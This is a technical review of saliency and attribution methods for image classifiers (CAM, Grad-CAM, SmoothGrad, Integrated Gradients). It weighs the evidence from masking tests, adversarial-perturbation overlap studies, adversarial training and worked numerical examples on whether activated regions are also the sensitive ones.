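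In the ImageNet localization test, c-MWP drew a wrong box or named the wrong class for 70.92% of images, compared with 57.20% for CAM, yet c-MWP had a slightly higher correlation with occlusion. The two tests used different images, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is a reason not to use localization accuracy as a substitute for measuring sensitivity.

The 0.25 figure was measured on VGG-16 in 2016, and there is no reason to expect the same value for ResNets or vision transformers, which use their late features differently.

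### Masking the activated region

A more practical test is to hide the most strongly highlighted part of the image and see how much worse the network does. *Region-CAM* ran this test with VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation images, masking every part of each image where the heat map exceeded 85% of its maximum.

| Heat map used for the mask | Top-1 accuracy | Change | Top-1 confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
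| No mask | 70.02% | | 83.81% | |
| LayerCAM | 68.45% | −1.57 | 82.88% | −0.93 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 65.31% | −4.71 | 81.11% | −2.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 62.53% | −7.49 | 79.51% | −4.30 |
| Region-CAM | 57.16% | −12.86 | 78.68% | −5.13 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently. Region-CAM adds up the positive gradients at several layers, then averages them over groups of positions with similar features. Its spatial pattern therefore comes from sensitivities, and the activations determine only how positions are grouped.

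All four masks lowered the network's accuracy, so the highlighted regions contain something it uses. But after masking the region with the highest Grad-CAM values, the network still kept 89% of its original accuracy. Perhaps that region mattered less than its values suggest, or the network could recognise the object from the rest of it. The mask may also have been very small.

The last possibility is a serious problem for the comparison, because a threshold set relative to the maximum hides different amounts of the picture for different maps. In a map with 100 positions, it may hide only one if the map has a single sharp peak, but 20 if the map has a flat plateau over the object. The larger mask will usually do more damage, even if the peak marks the most important place in the picture.

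The heat maps in this test tend to produce masks of different sizes. *Region-CAM* observes elsewhere that only a small subset of positions in LayerCAM's maps keeps high values. The Region-CAM method gives whole groups of positions the same value, so its mask tends to cover whole groups. Mask size alone could explain the order of the results. The experiment didn't equalise the masked areas, which it could have done by hiding a fixed share of the pixels, as Sattarzadeh and colleagues did. It also had no control with random masks of the same size and shape.

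The lack of a control also matters because random maps can do well on this kind of test, as Zimmermann and Loho found with the same type of network. Without a chance level for comparison, the drop of 7.49 points for Grad-CAM shows that the region contains useful evidence, but not that the network is more sensitive there than elsewhere.

### Sensitivity against contribution

Integrated Gradients measures contributions, so whether it agrees with a gradient map is a separate question from whether either one agrees with the activations. The clearest recent numbers come from *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (Rahman, Shuva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained networks to predict children's cognitive test scores from brain scans, then applied the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to the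 same networks.

In networks that predicted a number from tables of brain measurements, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.9596 in every selected configuration. The plain gradient had little or no correlation with either of them, and its correlation with Integrated Gradients was −0.35 for crystallized cognition, which is roughly accumulated knowledge. The comparison didn't include image classifiers, CAM or Grad-CAM.

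*MAC-Net* (2026), a related study of brain activity during tasks, found that three contribution methods agreed even more closely, with Spearman correlations above 0.996 between their rankings of the measurements. The methods were Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. *MAC-Net* notes that all three are gradient-based methods applied to one model with the same reference input, so their agreement doesn't establish that the explanations are biologically valid.

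These methods should also agree almost perfectly when a network is almost linear. If the gradient is constant from the baseline to the input, averaging it along the path doesn't change it. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients then exactly equals the gradient times the input. The high correlations may therefore reflect how close to linear these networks are more than how good the explanations are.

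The −0.35 has a less interesting possible cause as well. Rahman and colleagues averaged the signed values over participants first and took absolute values afterwards, and they acknowledge that this lets values cancel. The inputs were standardised, so a typical measurement is positive for about half the children and negative for the other half. In an invented linear model with two measurements, this is enough to reverse the ranking:

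| | Measurement A | Measurement B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Values for two children | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Contributions | 3 and −3 | 1 and 0 |
| Average gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Average contribution | 0 | 0.5 |

A ranks first by gradient and B ranks first by average contribution, even though A's contribution is larger than B's for one child and larger in absolute value for both. Taking the absolute value for each child before averaging would rank A first on both measures. Part of the negative correlation could therefore come from averaging before taking absolute values.

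### When two correct maps disagree

Sensitivity and contribution maps can both be correct even when the correlation between them is low. Higgs and colleagues could test this because their network forecasts Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with known equations. They calculated the true sensitivities from these equations, then built matching references for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The references don't depend on the trained network.

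The methods fell into three groups, each including its own reference. The first contained the gradient, the second contained gradient times input and similar methods whose baseline is built into the formula, and the third contained Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, whose baseline the user chooses. With one exception, the sizes of a method's values correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with its own group's reference, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference from another group. A gradient map can therefore show sensitivity accurately and still be a poor guide to contribution.

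Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell into separate groups in the Lorenz comparison, although they agreed almost perfectly in the brain studies. Much of the difference is probably due to whether the two methods shared a baseline. Both brain studies used a baseline of zero for both methods. The Lorenz comparison used the average state for Integrated Gradients and the all-zero state, which the system never visits, for gradient times input.

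*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) found that explanation methods often disagree across a wider range of models too. It compared six methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. It also found that practitioners tend to settle the disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. The study did not include CAM or Grad-CAM, so its results compare sensitivity with contribution, not with activation.

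SmoothGrad should agree with the plain gradient to the extent that the gradient stays stable when noise is added to the image. An unstable gradient can also lower the correlation with activation maps. Suppose the rapid fluctuations in a gradient map have three times the variance of its stable part and are unrelated to anything else. The gradient map then correlates at 0.5 with its stable part, and an activation map that also correlates at 0.5 with the stable part would correlate at only 0.25 with the plain gradient. Averaging over 50 noisy copies with independent fluctuations would raise this to 0.49. A low correlation between an activation map and a plain gradient map may therefore reflect a noisy gradient rather than a real difference in location. Comparing the activation map with SmoothGrad as well would help distinguish the two.

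### A correlation of 0.93 with "GradCAM"

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) appears to contradict the weak result for Grad-CAM. Šarčević and Frid trained a convolutional network to detect depression, using EEG recordings from 19 scalp electrodes in 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The electrode rankings from Integrated Gradients and the method labelled "GradCAM" had a Kendall correlation of 0.93, which means they disagree on the order of about 6 of the 171 electrode pairs.

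But Grad-CAM can't rank electrodes in this network, because its heat map runs along time and the last feature maps don't keep the electrodes separate. Šarčević and Frid therefore supplemented it with gradient times input to get values for individual electrodes. So the 0.93 looks like another comparison between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which should agree closely. Šarčević and Frid also looked at the time axis, where a Grad-CAM map has a pattern of its own, but the results there were comparatively unstable, so they concentrated on electrodes and frequency bands.

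In the same study, DeepSHAP, a contribution method that estimates Shapley values relative to a set of reference recordings, correlated at only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods. Permuting the signal at one electrode, which is a large change and uses no gradients, correlated at 0.89 with Integrated Gradients. Whether a method uses gradients evidently does not reliably predict which other methods it will agree with.

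Averaging also means the EEG and brain-scan figures can't be compared with the 0.254 for photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues computed a correlation for each picture and then averaged the correlations. The other studies averaged the maps over many people and then correlated the averages, which removes whatever is specific to one person. Suppose two methods share a common pattern with a variance of 1, and each adds its own unrelated pattern with a variance of 3 to every picture. Their correlation for a single picture is 0.25. Averaging each method's maps over 100 pictures shrinks the variance of the unrelated part to 0.03 and raises the correlation to 0.97. Two methods' averaged maps can therefore correlate almost perfectly even when their maps for any particular picture correlate weakly.

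### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually run Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients at the pixels, so a difference between the maps could come from the method or from the layer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that this skews any comparison, and they evaluate all the methods at the same layers. They also found that smoothing the finished maps greatly improved some methods. Their tests score how well a map highlights the correct image in a grid, and don't correlate activations with sensitivities.

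The correlation depends on the layer where sensitivity is measured, as a network with global average pooling shows. At the last feature maps, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is constant and is the same at every position within a feature map. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero activations therefore gives each activation times its gradient. Summed over the feature maps, this equals the CAM map divided by the number of positions, so the two maps have a correlation of exactly 1 unless they are flat. SmoothGrad gives a flat map at this layer, so its correlation with CAM is undefined. These results hold for any weights and any image. At the input pixels of the same network, the same methods can give almost any correlation.

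Some results in *Region-CAM* suggest that the layer matters in trained networks too. As an intermediate step, the method adds up the positive gradients at several layers, which gives a map of sensitivity alone. The table compares how well this map and others from the same ResNet-38 outline objects. The score is the average intersection over union with the objects' outlines, using the best threshold for each method.

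| Heat map | Ingredients | Layers | PASCAL VOC 2012, validation | MS COCO, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | activations, one weight per feature map | last | 45.30% | 20.15% |
| Grad-CAM | activations, one average gradient per feature map | last | 42.83% | 26.17% |
| LayerCAM | activations times local gradients | several | 52.34% | 31.43% |
| Sum of positive gradients | gradients only | several | 52.78% | 32.35% |

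The map without any activations did about as well as LayerCAM, which multiplies activations by gradients. Both did much better than the two maps from the last layer, so using several layers could matter more than including activations. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because neither CAM nor Grad-CAM was run on several layers.

The advantage also disappeared with VGG-16 on ImageNet, where the sum of positive gradients gave the right class and a good enough box for 43.1% of images, compared with 43.6% for Grad-CAM. *Region-CAM* attributes the scattered noise in VGG-16's gradient maps to its max pooling layers. Averaging the gradients over groups of positions with similar features raised the 43.1% to 51.7%, which fits Rao, Böhle and Schiele's findings about smoothing.

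So maps made only from sensitivities can find objects about as well as activation maps do, but the two kinds of map may still highlight different places. If one map covers exactly the front half of a dog and another exactly the back half, each has an intersection over union of 50% with the dog, but the two maps don't overlap.

None of these studies compares CAM, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with the raw activations of a single network. Selvaraju and colleagues come closest, but they included neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients, and their activation maps were already weighted for a class. Their correlation of 0.254 is for one activation method and one kind of sensitivity, so it can't be used as an estimate for the other pairs.

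## Do adversarial changes to an image fall on the strongly activated regions?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, optimised to alter the network's prediction, usually without a person noticing. Perturbations constrained to change whole blocks of neighbouring pixels tend to fall on the region CAM highlights. The overlap is weaker without that constraint, and single-pixel perturbations sometimes fall outside the object.

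The location of an adversarial perturbation is a second way to measure sensitivity, because an optimiser that can change an image only by a limited amount will make the changes where they have the most effect. The perturbation doesn't hide part of the image as a grey square does, and it is large enough to reverse the classifier's decision, whereas the plain gradient describes only very small changes.

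### What the location can reveal

Many attacks aim for a particular wrong answer, called the target class. Let D be the target class's score minus the original class's score, and let gᵢ be the derivative of D with respect to pixel i. If each pixel changes by a tiny amount δᵢ, D grows by Σ gᵢδᵢ. The best way to increase D depends on which kind of change the attack limits.

| What the attack limits | Best small perturbation | What its location shows |
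|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | Change each pixel in proportion to gᵢ | The gradient map |
| Largest change to any pixel | Change every pixel by the same amount | Almost nothing |
| Number of pixels, with a cap on each change | Change the pixels with the largest derivatives | The peaks of the gradient map |
| Number of blocks, with a cap on each change | Change the blocks with the largest total of absolute derivatives | Areas that are sensitive overall |

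Real attacks take many steps and the gradient changes along the way, so the table is only an approximation. It still shows that a perturbation that covers the whole image isn't evidence that the network is equally sensitive everywhere.

The derivative gᵢ also involves two classes. A perturbation that changes the prediction from "spaniel" to "bullfrog" can lower the spaniel score, raise the bullfrog score or do both. A CAM map for "spaniel" need not mark the places where changes raise the bullfrog score.

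### Grouped perturbations and CAM

In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) divided ImageNet pictures into blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and penalised perturbations for how many blocks they changed and how strongly. They compared their method, StrAttack, with Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, which limits the sum of squared changes without grouping pixels into blocks. Both attacks always succeeded on ImageNet. With random target classes, the C&W attack changed about 98% of the colour values in a picture, while StrAttack changed about 20%.

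To measure the overlap with CAM, Xu and colleagues marked the region where the map for the original class exceeded a threshold. Their score is

‖perturbation inside the region‖ / ‖whole perturbation‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the average was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the C&W attack. These numbers aren't percentages of the perturbation. Squaring them gives the share of the squared change that lies inside the region, which is on average at least 59% for StrAttack and 42% for the C&W attack.

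The chance level depends on the size of the region, which Xu and colleagues don't report with the two averages. If the region covered 30% of the picture, as in their later work, an evenly spread perturbation would score √0.3, or about 0.55, and both attacks would be above chance. But if the region covered 42%, an even spread would score 0.65, the same as the C&W attack.

StrAttack's higher score must come from changing blocks that CAM also activates strongly, not simply from changing fewer places. If an attack changed a single block chosen at random, and the region covered 30% of the picture, the score would be 1 about 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. An even spread would score 0.55, so concentrating a perturbation at random places lowers the expected score.

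Adversarial changes could still be concentrated in the strongly activated regions only because objects are usually in the middle of the picture. The published averages don't rule this out, because they include no comparison with CAM maps from other pictures.

Xu and colleagues also compared the perturbations with an adversarial saliency map, which is built from gradients and highlights pixels where a change would raise the target class's score and lower the original class's. StrAttack again scored higher than the C&W attack, but they concede that the improvement doesn't seem significant. So grouping the perturbed pixels clearly raised the overlap with the activation map, but raised the overlap with a sensitivity map only a little. This difference makes the higher CAM score harder to interpret, and some of the gain may come from blocks and CAM maps both being coarse.

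In some of the paper's pictures, the match looks closer than these averages suggest. In one, a few changes to the highlighted part of a stove are enough for the network to classify the image as a water ouzel, a kind of bird. These pictures are examples, and the paper measures the overlap only with the 500-image averages.

### The effect on the original and target classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the effect of each part of a perturbation. They removed the perturbation from one block of 13 by 13 pixels in a successful adversarial image. The block's sensitivity score is the amount the original class's score recovered plus the amount the target class's score fell.

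They call a block suppression-dominated if its effect on the original class is more than twice its effect on the target, promotion-dominated if the reverse is true, and balanced otherwise. In their example of a Japanese spaniel that the network classifies as a bullfrog, the suppressing blocks lie on the spaniel's face. When they chose "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer" as the target for the same picture, the promoting blocks moved. The region to which the decision is sensitive therefore depends on the alternative class.

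Across 5,000 adversarial examples, four attacks and two networks, blocks with stronger perturbations tended to have higher sensitivity scores. The correlation was strongest for StrAttack and weakest for IFGSM, which moves pixels in steps of equal size. The weaker correlation for IFGSM is expected from the table above, since equal steps carry little information about location.

Xu and colleagues then repeated the overlap test on a ResNet, marking the top 30% of each heat map. StrAttack again overlapped most and IFGSM least. The results were similar when they replaced CAM with Grad-CAM++ or RISE, which builds a heat map by hiding random parts of the picture. IFGSM's low score is weak evidence about whether activated regions are sensitive, because IFGSM perturbs the whole picture by design.

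They also tested how much of each perturbation was necessary. They dropped the least effective blocks, up to 30% of the total sensitivity score, and ran the attack again on the remaining ones. These are the results for the ResNet:

| Attack | Colour values changed, before | After | Size of perturbation (L2), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.625 | 1.87 |
| C&W | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.697 | 0.727 |
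| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.520 | 1.233 |
| StrAttack | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.250 | 1.132 |

EAD is a variant of the C&W attack that favours fewer changes. The restricted IFGSM attack succeeded on 96.7% of the images, and the other restricted attacks succeeded on all of them. The C&W attack normally changes nearly every colour value, but the restricted version reversed the decision by changing about 8% of them, with an overall perturbation only slightly larger.

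This seems to conflict with a 2018 result. Xu and colleagues deleted the smallest changes from C&W perturbations until as few values remained as in StrAttack's, and only 6.7% of the adversarial examples still worked. But they didn't rerun the attack afterwards. The many tiny changes contribute to the original perturbation, but larger changes in the most sensitive blocks can replace them.

Xu and colleagues tested the overlap most directly by confining the attack to the region CAM highlights for the original class. For a picture of a flatworm with "knot" as the target, the confined attack needed a much stronger perturbation, with the largest change in any block rising from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the original perturbation mainly promoted "knot", and the evidence for "knot" lies in a different part of the picture. If the activated region for "flatworm" were also the region where the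 decision was most sensitive, the confined attack should have needed little extra perturbation. This is a single picture, so we don't know how often confining the attack requires such a large increase.

### Does grouping create the overlap?

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, ran an attack with and without blocks, and show grouped perturbations next to CAM maps for six pictures. They say the perturbation covers the most discriminative parts of the object in five of them. The sixth shows a killer whale with a trainer, and they suggest that the network has learned to associate the two. They didn't compute an overlap score.

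When the attack could choose individual pixels, the perturbation sometimes fell outside the object. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to some background pixels having a stronger effect on the prediction than pixels on the object. An attack restricted to blocks of pixels chooses the blocks with the largest total effect, which usually cover the discriminative areas.

For the same network, the location of an adversarial change can depend on how many pixels the attack may alter. Suppose a block of 13 by 13 pixels on the background contains one pixel with a derivative of 10 and 168 with derivatives of zero. Another block of the same size lies on the object, and each of its 169 pixels has a derivative of 1. An attack that can change only one pixel changes the one on the background with the derivative of 10. An attack that can change one block, with the same cap on every pixel, changes the block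 on the object, because the derivatives there add up to 169 instead of 10.

Grouping also makes the attacks less efficient. On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues changed an average of 2,706 colour values without blocks and 7,711 with them. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, found a larger gap on a ResNet-152:

| Aim of the attack | Pixels changed without blocks | Pixels changed with blocks |
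|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 98 | 666 |
| The least likely class | 396 | 1,957 |

The pixels most useful to an attacker are evidently scattered, and grouping makes the optimiser also change many less useful pixels beside them. Grouping therefore probably produces part of the overlap with CAM.

CAM's grid is too coarse to match isolated sensitive pixels, so it is reasonable to sum sensitivity over blocks before comparing it with CAM. The block-level result supports the claim that activated areas tend to be sensitive overall, although the pixel-wise result shows that the most sensitive individual pixels can be outside them.

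Heshmati and colleagues also report an overlap score, and their attack scored better than StrAttack. But they used the adversarial saliency map as the reference instead of CAM, so the score measures the overlap between two kinds of sensitivity. They note that the perturbations for the ordinary networks they tested fell only partly on the object.

### When the decision changes but the map survives

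A perturbation can change a network's decision without disrupting its activation map. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog until the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999, but the Grad-CAM maps for the cat and dog classes still located the two animals. If activation and sensitivity were closely tied, one might expect the perturbation to disrupt the maps too.

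"Grad-CAM" presents this result as evidence that its maps are robust to adversarial noise. The result also shows that a map can correctly locate an object that has almost no influence on the predicted label. A user who looked only at the cat map could not tell that the network had predicted "airliner".

Probabilities may make the reversal look more complete than it is. For "airliner" to have a probability of 0.9999, its class score must exceed the cat's by at least ln(9,999), or about 9.2. The attack could achieve this by raising the airliner score without changing the cat score. The network's evidence for the cat would then be intact, and an unchanged cat map would be correct.

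A heat map can also keep its shape while its values shrink. Software usually scales each map to its own maximum, which hides the drop. Xu and colleagues put the maps for the original and altered pictures on a common scale in one example, a badger altered so that the network classified it as a computer. The region supporting "badger" became weaker, and the one supporting "computer" became stronger. They also found that an attack changing a ResNet-152's prediction from "table lamp" to "studio couch" weakened the feature maps in the last layers that respond to lamps and strengthened those that respond to sofas.

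The airliner example shows that the location of the activations for one class can stay the same while the decision changes. It doesn't show that adversarial perturbations leave activations unchanged.

### Does adversarial training tighten the link?

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on adversarial images. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier experiments in which this training also made the gradient maps sparser, with fewer bright pixels, and closer to what a person would consider relevant.

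Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To first order, the most they can change the score is ε Σ |∂S/∂xᵢ|. Training the network to resist this attacker therefore works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. Such penalties tend to push small values to zero, which is the basic reason for the sparsity.

For example, a linear classifier could have two input pixels. Pixel A differs by 0.5 between the two classes and pixel B by 0.25, and the scores of the two classes must differ by 1.

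| Penalty on the weights | Weight of A | Weight of B | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both solutions separate the classes equally well. The penalty on absolute values sets pixel B's weight to zero because pixel A gives more separation per unit of weight. In a linear classifier the weights are the gradient, so the gradient map for the second solution has one bright pixel instead of two.

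Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-class networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. As the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow, and ε and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises the average sum of absolute derivatives plus a multiple of a measure of complexity. The theorem concerns a training objective that matches adversarial training only for certain loss functions, and it doesn't cover deep convolutional networks. In supporting experiments, adversarial training reduced the average sum of absolute derivatives and made the gradients sparser.

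Those experiments measure properties of the gradient, not its agreement with activation maps. A sparse gradient map can still have its few bright pixels outside the activated region. The two-pixel example favours the pixel with the greater contrast between the classes, and that contrast is a property of the data that doesn't depend on any internal activation.

If gradients follow objects more closely after adversarial training, their pixel-level overlap with CAM should increase, since CAM also tends to highlight objects. Top-k overlap would show this change, but rank correlation might not, because it also counts the nearly arbitrary order of a sparse map's many near-zero values. At the last feature maps of a network with global average pooling, the gradient is still the same at every position, so adversarial training can't affect the spatial agreement there.

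Heshmati and colleagues provide some visual evidence from two networks designed to resist attacks. Their grouped perturbations for these networks became visible, replacing important parts of the original object with recognisable features of the target class. This suggests that fooling a robust network requires changing features that people would recognise too, but the evidence consists of two sample pictures, and neither is compared with an activation map.

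### Sensitivity of all the probabilities

Fisher information offers another way to map sensitivity, and it doesn't require choosing a target class. It measures how much a tiny change to the image alters the full set of class probabilities. If p_c is the probability of class c, the value for pixel i is

Fᵢ = Σ_c p_c (∂ log p_c / ∂xᵢ)²

For a medical classifier that chooses between "disease" and "no disease", this simplifies to

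Fᵢ = p(1 − p) (∂S/∂xᵢ)²

where p is the probability of disease and S is the difference between the two class scores. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel in a scan. The Fisher map therefore ranks the pixels in exactly the same order as the absolute gradient of S, and its rank correlation with any activation map is the same too.

The brightness differs between scans. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a confident diagnosis gives a map about 25 times fainter even if the gradient is identical. A doctor could wrongly conclude from the faint map that the classifier made little use of the scan, when it only means that a tiny change to the scan would hardly alter the probabilities.

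## What would agreement between the maps establish?

If an activation map and a sensitivity map highlight the same region, that region may well have mattered to the class score. But agreement doesn't prove that it did, or that the region favours one class over another. The two maps measure different things, so they can also disagree without either being wrong.

### The case for trusting agreement

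Let a be an activation and g the derivative of the class score with respect to it. A small change δ in the activation changes the score by about gδ. Setting the activation to zero is a change of −a, so the score should fall by about

a × g

The product of the activation and the gradient is large only if neither is close to zero. If they have the same sign, the activation supports the class, because removing it lowers the score. Removing it raises the score if the signs differ. A researcher who can't test every position should therefore start with the ones where both are large and the signs match.

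The argument applies to one feature map at a time. A position can be active through one feature and sensitive through another. The activation and sensitivity maps are then both bright there, even though the product of activation and sensitivity is zero for every feature.

The estimate also assumes that the slope stays at g as the input goes to zero. Ancona and colleagues show that the exact effect of removing one input has the same form, but with the average slope between zero and the current value in place of g. Any error in the estimate therefore comes from changes in the slope over that range.

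Ancona and colleagues prove that five methods give identical values for a linear model, whose slope never changes, if their baselines are zero. The five are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, removing one input at a time, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards and divides it among the units of each layer. The five methods also coincided in practice on a very shallow network that classified the sentiment of texts, where each word contributed to the output independently of its context.

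The plain gradient, which is not one of the five, can disagree with them even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of forecasting total capital as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The forecast is almost ten times as sensitive to the second investment, but the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000.

### Where the estimate fails

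The simplest function for which the estimate fails is a product, f = x₁x₂. At the point (1, 1), the output and both partial derivatives equal 1.

| Quantity at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value × gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drop when only this input is set to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

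The estimate is correct for removing either input alone. It gives a drop of 2 for removing both, but the output drops by only 1, because once one input is zero the other has no effect.

At (4, 0), the first input has a value of 4 and a gradient of 0, and the second has a value of 0 and a gradient of 4. Only the first is activated and only the second is sensitive, so value times gradient is zero for both. Yet the two inputs jointly determine the output, since raising the second from 0 to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 4. An activation map and a sensitivity map could disagree completely here and both be informative.

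Redundant features cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ but can't exceed 1, and both inputs are 1. Both gradients are zero, so the estimate is zero for each input. That is correct for removing either one alone, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A dog's two ears could work this way in a classifier that needs only one of them.

### From agreement to faithfulness

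Two maps can agree because their formulas share a term. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP is the same as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are rectified linear units. If the network also has no bias terms, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with zero baselines give the same map too. This holds for Integrated Gradients because scaling the input by a positive factor doesn't change the gradient, so the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input equals the gradient at the input.

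All four methods therefore return the same map for a nonlinear network, and that map can still be a poor guide to what happens when an input is removed. For example, the output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 1 at the point (2, 1), where all four methods assign 2 to the first input and −1 to the second. Removing the first input lowers the output by only 1, half the value the methods assign to it, because the rectified linear unit stops the output from falling below zero.

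CAM and SmoothGrad have less in common, so agreement between them is better evidence. But both can follow edges, which appear in heat maps even when a network has random weights, and both may tend to highlight the middle of the picture because the object is usually there.

Agreement between two maps is weaker evidence that they are faithful if unfaithful maps would often agree too. Suppose, for illustration, that two faithful maps agree on 90% of pictures. If two unfaithful maps agree on 10%, then agreement multiplies the odds that the maps are faithful by 9. If shared biases make unfaithful maps agree on 60% of pictures, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

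Even if the maps agree, we still need to test whether the region affects the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) calls this property causal validity and gives the example of a tumour region that Grad-CAM highlights on a tissue slide. If covering the region makes the prediction worse, the region influenced the model. The paper treats this separately from whether the highlighted region makes sense to a pathologist, since a model can satisfy either condition without the other.

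### From agreement to class-specific evidence

A region can be strongly activated and affect the score without helping to distinguish the most likely classes. Suppose a fin detector adds 6 to the scores for both "tiger shark" and "great white shark", and a stripe detector elsewhere in the picture adds 1 to the "tiger shark" score only. The maps for both classes are brightest on the fin, but "tiger shark" scores higher because of the stripes.

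Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how often heat maps fail to separate a network's two most probable classes. For each image, they made a map for each class and calculated what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. They used the correctly classified images from random samples of 1,000 validation images. A method passed if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

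This is a lenient standard, since two unrelated masks of this size would share only 5% of their pixels on average, but several methods still failed it. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. A value below 0.05 is a pass, and a value near 1 means the overlaps were mostly above 50%. DenseNet-201 appears twice because Williamson and colleagues tried two of its layers.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalization |
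|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

These p-values don't measure the size of the overlap. With hundreds of pictures, a median only slightly below 50% could produce a very small p-value.

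The choice of layer reversed the result for four of the six methods on DenseNet-201. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to the last convolution having, on average, fewer than 20 active feature maps per class, which are highly specific to the class. The reversal may instead occur because a heat map from this layer leaves out most of what determines the score. In the standard DenseNet-201 design, that convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier.

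High overlap can also reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the method. In a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the final feature maps shows each position's exact contribution, except that it omits negative values. If the maps for two dog breeds coincide there, the two scores draw on the same positions. The maps correctly show what raised each score, but they don't explain why one breed scored higher than the other.

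The method called CASE is designed to answer that second question. It takes the gradient for the chosen class and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it:

g′ = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

Here g is the gradient for the chosen class, h is the average gradient for the confused classes and g·h is their dot product. CASE then uses g′ to weight the activations. The second most probable class is often one of the confused classes, so CASE by design removes much of the evidence that the chosen class shares with it. Its success on the overlap test is therefore not very surprising.

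A second experiment measured how far the network's confidence fell after masking the brightest 5% of pixels. On ResNet-50, the probability fell by an average of 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, which isn't a significant difference. On VGG-19, it fell by 0.132 with CASE, significantly less than with LayerCAM (0.154) or Score-CAM (0.147), although both had failed the overlap test on that network. Williamson and colleagues suggest that masking strongly activated regions shared by several classes can reduce confidence more than masking the regions that distinguish the classes. The output can therefore depend on a strongly activated region that isn't class-specific.

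### From overlap with the object to a correct explanation

Both maps can highlight the dog in a picture of a dog and still be wrong, because the classifier may have relied on something else, as in the example of trains recognised by their tracks. Draelos and Carin add that nobody can draw a correct reference map by hand, because anyone who understood a network well enough to outline the regions it used wouldn't need a heat map.

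Innani and colleagues describe a similar case in pathology, where a map that highlights the edge of a slide gives a pathologist little clinical insight. The map is still the correct explanation if the classifier used that edge.

Overlap with the object is still useful, for example in weakly supervised segmentation, which tries to outline objects using a network trained only on labels for whole pictures. A method that highlights the whole object helps with this task even if the classifier used only part of the object, and Draelos and Carin recommend Grad-CAM's larger maps for it.

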